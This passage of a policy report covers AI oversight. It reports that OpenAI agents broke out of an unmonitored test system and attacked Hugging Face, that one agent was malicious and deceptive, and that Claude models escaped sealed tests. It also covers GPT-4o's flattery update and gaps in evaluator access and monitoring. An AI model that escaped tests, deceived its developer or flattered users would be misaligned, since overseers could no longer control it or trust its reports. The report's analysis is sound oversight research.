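| 20 | OpenAI discloses earlier misbehaviour by an unreleased model |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role in the attack |

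On this timeline, OpenAI took nine to eleven days to discover the activity that began on 9 July, and the victim announced the break-in first. The journalist Harry Booth reported that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) claims that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is clearly right for the unreleased model, which reportedly did most of the work, because a test shortly before release would have come after the attack. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that week that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm".

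Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack, but the result gave little warning of Sol's part in it. In Sol's system card, dated 9 July, the day the agents apparently began trying to get out, Apollo reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Late testing doesn't explain this. Apollo was testing for something different, and the agents in the incident ran without guardrails in a setting that rewarded hacking.

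Earlier tests of the unreleased model might have helped, but OpenAI already had reasons to worry. Mowshowitz mentions warnings in Sol's system card and months of earlier escapes from test environments. Because no one was watching the test system, the incident supports Apollo's case for examining a company's procedures more than its case for testing checkpoints. An outsider who could ask which systems had no monitoring might have found the gap. METR's spring review, which examined internal monitoring, shows that even such a review doesn't guarantee that a company will close every gap in time.

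OpenAI afterwards let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and focused mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But the team used an estimated $400,000 worth of AI processing at OpenAI's expense, because there were too many transcripts for people to read.

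The team analysed the transcripts mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a minor part in the incident, and found that the AI analysts could be too generous in their assessments. One failed to state explicitly that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that the period and the list of questions were too narrow, and that the team could not question the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented the investigators from testing how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

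In response to the incident, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new isolation, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

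Anthropic had similar trouble. Its Claude models got out of supposedly sealed tests and into outside organisations' systems, and METR was investigating those cases in October, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, METR and Redwood began a three-week pilot inside the company. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the OpenAI computers they used never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps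 affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, of which Apollo's has the most detailed public terms.

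| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 July to 11 August | From October | Four months, announced in November |
| Staff | Two | Six | Six |
| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control |
| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
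| Publication | Broad summary, with redactions the evaluators can't disclose | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |

At Anthropic, METR's staff have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

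So far, only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Apollo will test four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims are useful because evidence could prove them wrong. Apollo will have six people on the work for four months, or about 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

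Under the other agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests after post-training. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and also plans another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

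### Confidentiality and the promised access

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping some things secret. Copying a training set would mean taking terabytes of data, which a company can prevent by making evaluators work on its own computers and limiting what leaves them. But an evaluator could reveal a new training method in one sentence. Apollo Research calls the first kind of secret diffuse and the second concentrated, and acknowledges that companies usually protect concentrated secrets with non-disclosure agreements. Companies have more reason to worry when one organisation works inside two rivals, as METR does.

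Some company secrets are also relevant to safety. If a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to read, for example, the evaluator needs to know about the method, and the public has good reason to want to know about the effect. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap causes many of the disputes over redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which Anthropic heavily redacted, illustrates the difficulty.

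Other industries manage similar conflicts. Auditors see financial results before investors do, and chip manufacturers handle the designs of competing customers. But auditors and manufacturers follow established rules or have commercial reputations to protect. OpenAI points out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and says it expects to deepen these relationships.

Critics reply that OpenAI promised much more than it has delivered. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list.

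Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but it can cite security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the real reason was embarrassment.

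On these terms, evaluators at OpenAI don't have employee-like access, but they can still learn far more than testers could under the company's 2025 contracts. METR's staff at Anthropic already have broader access, which makes it harder to argue that such access is impractical. It is less clear whether they can use it well. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people can't read everything an AI company produces, but they can choose what to read, and a company that doesn't know what they will choose has to take more care with all of it.

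Independence also depends on who pays. METR and Apollo are specialists with reputations to lose, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and could choose others next time. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire also complicates Goodfire's independence. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the company down.

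Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The evaluators' power is mainly to publish what they find. If METR found a dangerous tendency halfway through OpenAI's largest training run, it could tell the staff immediately, but OpenAI would decide whether to stop the run.

### Employees and former employees

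Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does. They see failed tests, ignored warnings and arguments about release dates, and they don't have to ask for access. They may also misunderstand what they see or have a grievance, and an outsider usually can't tell whether either is true without documents.

Companies can penalise employees for speaking out. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns and for protection from retaliation.

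California's SB 53 now protects some whistleblowers. Frontier developers may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to managers with power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers a fairly small group, and an engineer in another department would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The embedded evaluators aren't the developer's employees, so SB 53 would probably not protect them either.

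The law has not ended suspicion about dismissals. News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, in disputed circumstances. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio.

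Their concern doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But remaining staff may become more cautious if they see colleagues who worked with outside investigators lose their jobs, whatever the reason. Evaluators would then learn less from the new arrangements, because they rely on employees to tell them where to look.

If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved contact list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This protects trade secrets, but it makes Apollo a poor choice for employees who fear being identified. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. In an interview, an employee could say which test or log deserved attention, and an evaluator with access to the records could check the claim without naming the source.

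## Monitoring AI systems after release

A small team of evaluators inside a company can examine only a fraction of what a model does. After release, millions of people try the model on tasks nobody planned for, and failures too rare to appear in testing start to occur every day.

Whoever monitors a released system has to decide which effects to watch, collect usage records and incident reports, repeat tests on the live system, and study the people it affects. If something goes wrong, the developer has to find the cause and then correct or withdraw the system.

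### Failures too rare for testing

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. If testers run 10,000 independent conversations, their chance of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Suppose a chatbot fails in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and its developers test it on 10,000 conversations before release. They will probably release it without having seen the failure, which will then happen about ten times a day if the chatbot has a million conversations a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it beforehand, they would need about 300,000 test conversations. Passing all 10,000 tests would be weak evidence of safety, because that result would be consistent (at 95% confidence) with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day.

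This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the failure occurs only in very long conversations, which make up 1% of use, and affects 1 in 1,000 of them. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000. Testers who run 10,000 long conversations will almost certainly find the failure, but those who try only short ones never will. A small number of tests can therefore reveal a rare failure if testers know which conditions to test, but they often learn this only from real use.

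A failure that happens ten times a day can also go unnoticed for a while. If one affected user in a hundred complains, the developer receives one complaint every ten days. An automated filter might catch nine of the ten cases each day, but if its false-alarm rate were 0.1%, staff would have to find those nine among about 1,000 conversations flagged by mistake.

### Choosing what to watch

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' views on what to monitor and what hinders monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as NIST AI 800-4. Most of the team belonged to CAISI, the NIST centre that also tests unreleased models.

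The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts, and 157 people from companies, universities and testing organisations. (NIST gives the total as more than 250, but these figures add up to 216.) They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the researchers sorted passages from the papers the same way. The table lists the six kinds of monitoring they identified and some of the obstacles.

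| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few verified answers to compare with; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operations | Whether the service is consistent | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Records don't reveal what users intended; surveys attract unhappy users |
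| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Many organisations don't look for breaches of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not show up in any single case |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. That is plausible, but the counts also depend on who attended the workshop and which papers the team chose, and they can't show which obstacle causes the most harm.

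Some problems affected every kind of monitoring. Participants complained about cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and companies' reluctance to share information. They also lacked agreed standards, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

Participants wanted organisations to establish a baseline and decide in advance how large a change should trigger a review. For example, a tax office might find that its chatbot answers 96% of questions correctly at launch, and decide to investigate if the figure falls below 93%. In a random sample of 500 answers, chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall. But someone who knows tax law has to check the answers, and the office has to keep paying for these checks after launch.

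### Who holds the evidence

Different organisations hold different parts of the evidence, and outsiders can get only some of it.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What outsiders can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and activity logs | The developer, or a customer that built a product on the model | Their own conversations, and published summaries |
| Complaints and ratings | The developer or the product's maker | Complaints that users post publicly |
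| Tests of the live system | Whoever runs the tests | Their own results, often without knowing about hidden changes to the system |
| Effects on users and other people | Employers, schools, hospitals and the people themselves | Surveys, interviews and experiments, with consent |
| Incident reports | Authorities and public databases | Database entries; official reports are mostly confidential |
| Use of a downloaded model | Whoever runs the copy | Download counts, and what users choose to disclose |

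Even the developer may know little about products that other companies build on its model. Those companies would have to monitor use themselves and share what they learn, but contracts and privacy law may forbid this. Employers can also miss what their staff do with AI on personal accounts.

Removing names from the records doesn't fully protect users, because the time and details of an activity may be enough to identify someone. Anthropic's Clio tool deals with this by grouping similar conversations and showing staff a summary of each group. Broader groups protect privacy better but make a small, dangerous group of conversations easier to miss. Clio also can't determine why a user asked for something.

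The largest published studies of usage depend on developers' cooperation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used software to classify more than a million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so no researcher had to read them. By the end of that period, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, while only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

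The study left out business accounts, users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of having their conversations used for training, and banned accounts. These choices protected privacy, but they also removed children and many of the people OpenAI had caught misusing the product. The results are therefore a good guide to ordinary adult use but not to some of the most worrying uses.

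A small percentage of users can also be a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how it measured them could change the estimate considerably. The figure also didn't measure whether ChatGPT had helped these people or made things worse.

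Researchers have to study users over time to learn about effects like these. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, which makes the results harder to interpret.

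### Repeating tests and tracing causes

A released system can get worse even if its developer never changes the model's parameters. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's servers and software degraded some of Claude's answers. One fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine change increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

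Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its usual tests had missed a decline in the quality of Claude's responses, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users complained, but their reports were confusing because the faults overlapped and affected different hardware. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic promised to run tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, because tests on a correctly configured copy would not have found these faults.

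In other cases, training causes the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

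OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later, which took about a day. It suspected that a combination of changes had made the model more flattering, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer flattering answers, so training on their ratings can encourage flattery. A company that monitored only user satisfaction might have considered the update a success.

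The cause of harm to a person is harder to trace than the cause of a change in style. If someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and becomes ill, the illness might have happened anyway, or the person might have found the same advice elsewhere. The fault might also lie in the product built around the model. Investigators need the conversation, the exact model version and settings, and often medical records, but different organisations hold these.

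### Correcting or withdrawing a system

A developer can often limit the damage before it fully understands the cause. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five kinds of measures:

- blocking particular users or groups
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering outputs
- prohibiting certain uses, such as high-stakes decisions
- shutting the model down

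In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of requests customers can make each hour. The higher limit makes it practical to build agents that work for long periods, and some people use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and tells customers and the authorities. It removes the limit months later, after identifying the attackers and introducing further restrictions.

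Testers might well have missed this danger before release, because it came from a combination of the model, the higher limit and software that users wrote later. Shutting down a model that a hospital depends on can also cause harm if there is no replacement. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on possible restrictions with customers in advance and decide who has the authority to impose them. Competition discourages such restrictions, because a company that withdraws a product may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

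Corrections often come too late to protect the first victims. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, but the hackers had already broken into a few of their targets. Monitoring probably prevented further break-ins, and it also produced evidence about how attackers were using the model.

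### Incident databases

Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database. Their criteria differ. They depend heavily on news coverage, so they record strange or dramatic failures better than common ones. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. AI may have become more dangerous, but people also used it more and journalists wrote about it more. To calculate an incident rate, researchers would need figures on how often people used each system, and companies rarely publish them.

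*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which collects reports of side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers. The paper proposes a register of frontier models that would include a summary of how each developer monitors its model after release. A government could then at least see which developers had no serious monitoring.

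Even established reporting systems miss most cases. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of drug side effects went unreported. Voluntary reports about AI probably miss an even larger share of harms, because doctors at least know which drug a patient took, while someone harmed by an AI system may not know that a company used AI.

### Reporting duties in the EU and California

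The EU and California now require some developers to report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report them to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives its signatories specific deadlines, listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California's rules are in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

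| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches | Death or injury from stolen or altered parameters or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
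| First report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Follow-up | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Developer may amend its report |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on that duty, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model may therefore have to report an incident under different rules from those that apply to the model's developer.

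California's definition is narrow. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A chatbot that gave ten people a day dangerous medical advice would probably not qualify, even if some of them died.

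Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state also concluded that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face during testing fell below the threshold. OpenAI later asked California to extend the law to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). A high harm threshold saves officials from sorting through minor complaints, but it also excludes near misses, which they could learn from before anyone gets hurt.

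Members of the public can also report through a confidential portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary, but Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymous, so the public won't learn which models were involved, and outside researchers won't know which ones to test for the dangerous failures they read about.

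*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The problem matters beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's will require reports within 72 hours.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Most of these corrections depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A developer that releases a model's parameters for anyone to download can later remove the files from its website or publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. A participant in NIST's workshops called these models "impossible to retract", and O'Brien and colleagues say the restrictions they propose are largely unenforceable for such models.

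Models that people can download are harder to monitor because no central operator has access to the conversations. A developer might know that its model has been downloaded a million times, but not how many people use it or for what. Running a copy on their own computers gives both customers and criminals more privacy.

Open weights let researchers keep an exact copy of a model, study its internal workings, and repeat an experiment years later without the developer's permission. If they find a failure, they can publish a test that others can run on the same version. With a closed model, the developer may replace that version before anyone has confirmed the result.

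A developer can't undo the release of a model's parameters, so it needs to test more thoroughly beforehand, including how dangerous the model becomes if someone deliberately retrains it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing the parameters of its gpt-oss models, by training a version to perform as well as possible on biological and cyber tasks. Such a test depends on the retraining methods known at the time. If someone later finds a better method, the copies already released become more dangerous, and the developer can do little about it.

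### Using the findings to plan the next model

Developers should turn failures found after release into tests for the next model. In the medical example, they could run 10,000 long conversations. If none failed, they could be 95% confident that the failure affected no more than 3 in 10,000 long conversations, or about three of the million daily conversations. The upper limit was 300 a day after 10,000 ordinary test conversations without a failure.

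Developers should also compare the failure rate before release with the rate in real use. If testers found one failure per 10,000 conversations and users encountered ten per 10,000, the tests were probably too easy or covered the wrong situations. Running more of the same tests on the next model would repeat the mistake. Developers can sample real conversations to find out which situations are missing, if users have agreed to this or the developer can protect their privacy.

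Findings about what caused a failure matter most for the training plan. OpenAI's experience with flattery was a reason to reconsider how it used ratings as a reward, while Anthropic's server faults called for changes to testing and operations. If users discover an unexpected dangerous ability, the developer should assume that the next model will have it too, and improve security before training produces checkpoints worth stealing. The time it took to correct earlier failures can help the developer decide how slowly to expand access to the next model.

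These findings often arrive late. OpenAI was already training a new model six days before it released Astra, so evidence from Astra's users could not influence how that training began. It could still influence the new model's post-training, testing and release if the people monitoring Astra shared it with the people working on the new model.

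## Deciding which rules apply when research and release overlap

In one week in early September 2026, OpenAI was training a new model, using AI in its own work and selling GPT-6 Astra. A single general-purpose model can have all three roles. Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to use in their work while it was finishing the model's training. After release, the model was also a product, and researchers could continue studying it.

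Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI laws have inherited product law's assumption that development comes before use, and that this assumption doesn't fit AI. If employees use a model to design its successor, a flaw in the model could affect a future product before any outsider has used the model itself.

### The research exclusion in the EU's AI Act

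Three provisions of the AI Act exempt research:

- **Article 2(6)** exempts systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts their output.
- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.
- **Article 3(63)** leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market out of the definition of a general-purpose model.

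A university that builds and uses a model only to study proteins can rely on Article 2(6). But a company that uses the same model for mathematics and payroll software can hardly claim that the model's sole purpose is scientific research. A company developing a chatbot can rely on Article 2(8) until it offers the chatbot to customers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, not from the small experiments before it. Everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk throughout.

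It is unclear how this fits with the research exclusion. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a developer that never does so may not be a provider. Two companies could run identical training and have different duties because only one plans to sell the result. Either company could also change its plans during training.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved the draft in July 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025). The Commission's page for them lists no revised edition, but the AI Act itself has changed since their adoption. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became applicable on 27 July 2026 and aims to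 simplify the rules and reduce overlaps with other laws.

### Internal use under European law

The May 2026 version of Pistillo's commentary calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. The argument that it does starts with the Act's application to providers that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. A model becomes part of a system once the developer adds components such as a user interface. According to the Act's preamble, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply, even though the company has no customers for the model.

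The Commission's guidelines treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that screens job applicants for a Dublin office would clearly qualify, but one that writes software is harder to classify. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. If that code runs a product sold in Europe, the model looks essential, although the company could reply that its engineers could do the same work more slowly. A model used to train the next model is even harder to classify, because the product it would be essential for doesn't exist yet.

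Opponents of this reading can point to the research exclusions and to a sentence in the preamble that exempts purely internal processes from the duties for models if they are inessential and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the preamble offers some support to both sides. Opponents can also argue that a system used only by employees in San Francisco is not in service in the Union, although the use of its output in the Union might be enough to bring it under the Act.

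Pistillo suggests that the rules on scope and the research exclusions can complement each other. Kwon and Casper also think the wording suggests that internal use is covered, and they read the exemption for scientific research as narrow. This seems the better reading for a system that does a company's everyday work in Europe, but it is much less convincing for a model that a few researchers use only in experiments.

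Even the broader reading would give officials limited information. Kwon and Casper note that developers following the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. Until then, the main document is the company's general safety framework, which describes the company's methods but contains little about any particular model.

Officials may also settle many of these questions in private. The AI Office has mainly relied on voluntary technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Private discussions may fix problems faster than a court case would, but other developers would not learn which rules apply.

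### California's reports on internal use

California's SB 53 avoids the argument about scope by explicitly covering internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment. Kodama and Chen point out that these summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing.

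A quarterly summary can easily come too late. A quarter has 13 weeks, so if the reporting dates are unrelated to a company's development schedule, six weeks of secret internal use, as with Mythos Preview, have about a 46% chance of including a reporting date. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, which would have been long enough for two summaries.

A developer has to keep a product fairly stable for its customers, but it can retrain an internal system or connect it to new tools at any time between reports. SB 53 doesn't specify which changes require a new disclosure before the next summary. Kwon and Casper add that the law requires developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company but doesn't define the term.

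The state receives only the developer's summary, not the underlying test data, and nobody independent has to check the summary. New York's similar law will require developers to register, so officials will know which companies to question, but they won't have a list of those companies' internal systems.

Developers themselves may struggle to judge whether their controls work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on research priorities from a scientific meeting in Singapore, warn that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI internally. A developer might truthfully report in a summary that a monitor checked every action, even though the monitor was a related model with the same blind spots. A useful summary would include how often people checked the monitor's decisions and how many mistakes they found.

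### Limited previews and updates

Under the AI Act, a model is on the market as soon as someone supplies it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge and regardless of how many users a preview has. Giving one French bank commercial access would be enough. A preview offered only to American companies, even fifty of them, would not count unless one of them built the model into a system that it offered in Europe. In that case, the original developer would normally be responsible for the model, but if the developer had clearly ruled out use in the Union, the company offering the system would be responsible instead.

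SB 53 defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving a paying customer an early checkpoint is therefore deployment, but giving Apollo Research the same checkpoint to test is not. Giving a company free access in return for reporting faults could count as either deployment or evaluation. Developers have an incentive to call it evaluation, because they must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model. Whether the company may use the model's answers in its business would be a better guide than the name of the programme.

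In the EU, the legal status of an updated model does not depend on its version number. If OpenAI retrains Astra and sells it under a new number, it is still the same model, and OpenAI must keep the documentation and risk assessment up to date. If OpenAI kept the name but replaced the model with one from a new large pre-training run, the lifecycle would start again.

Developers have considerable freedom to decide whether an update needs a new assessment. Under the Code of Practice, they must reassess a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that the developer decides which changes are material. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies.

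The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users more would have been a difficult case if either set of rules had already applied. It changed the model's behavior without obviously giving it new abilities, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not need to reassess the model or write a new report.

### Modification by another company

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes the change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

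If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The table applies both versions to two hypothetical models, a frontier model and a smaller one.

| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | Limit if the modifier knows this figure | Limit if it can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with systemic risk | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
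| Smaller general-purpose model | 5 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |

For the frontier model, the limit is 31 times higher if the modifier knows the original compute than if it doesn't. A company that retrains the model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the limit if the original developer has published its compute, but becomes a provider if the figure is secret and can't be estimated. The original developer's secrecy can therefore create duties for another company, even though the modified model is the same.

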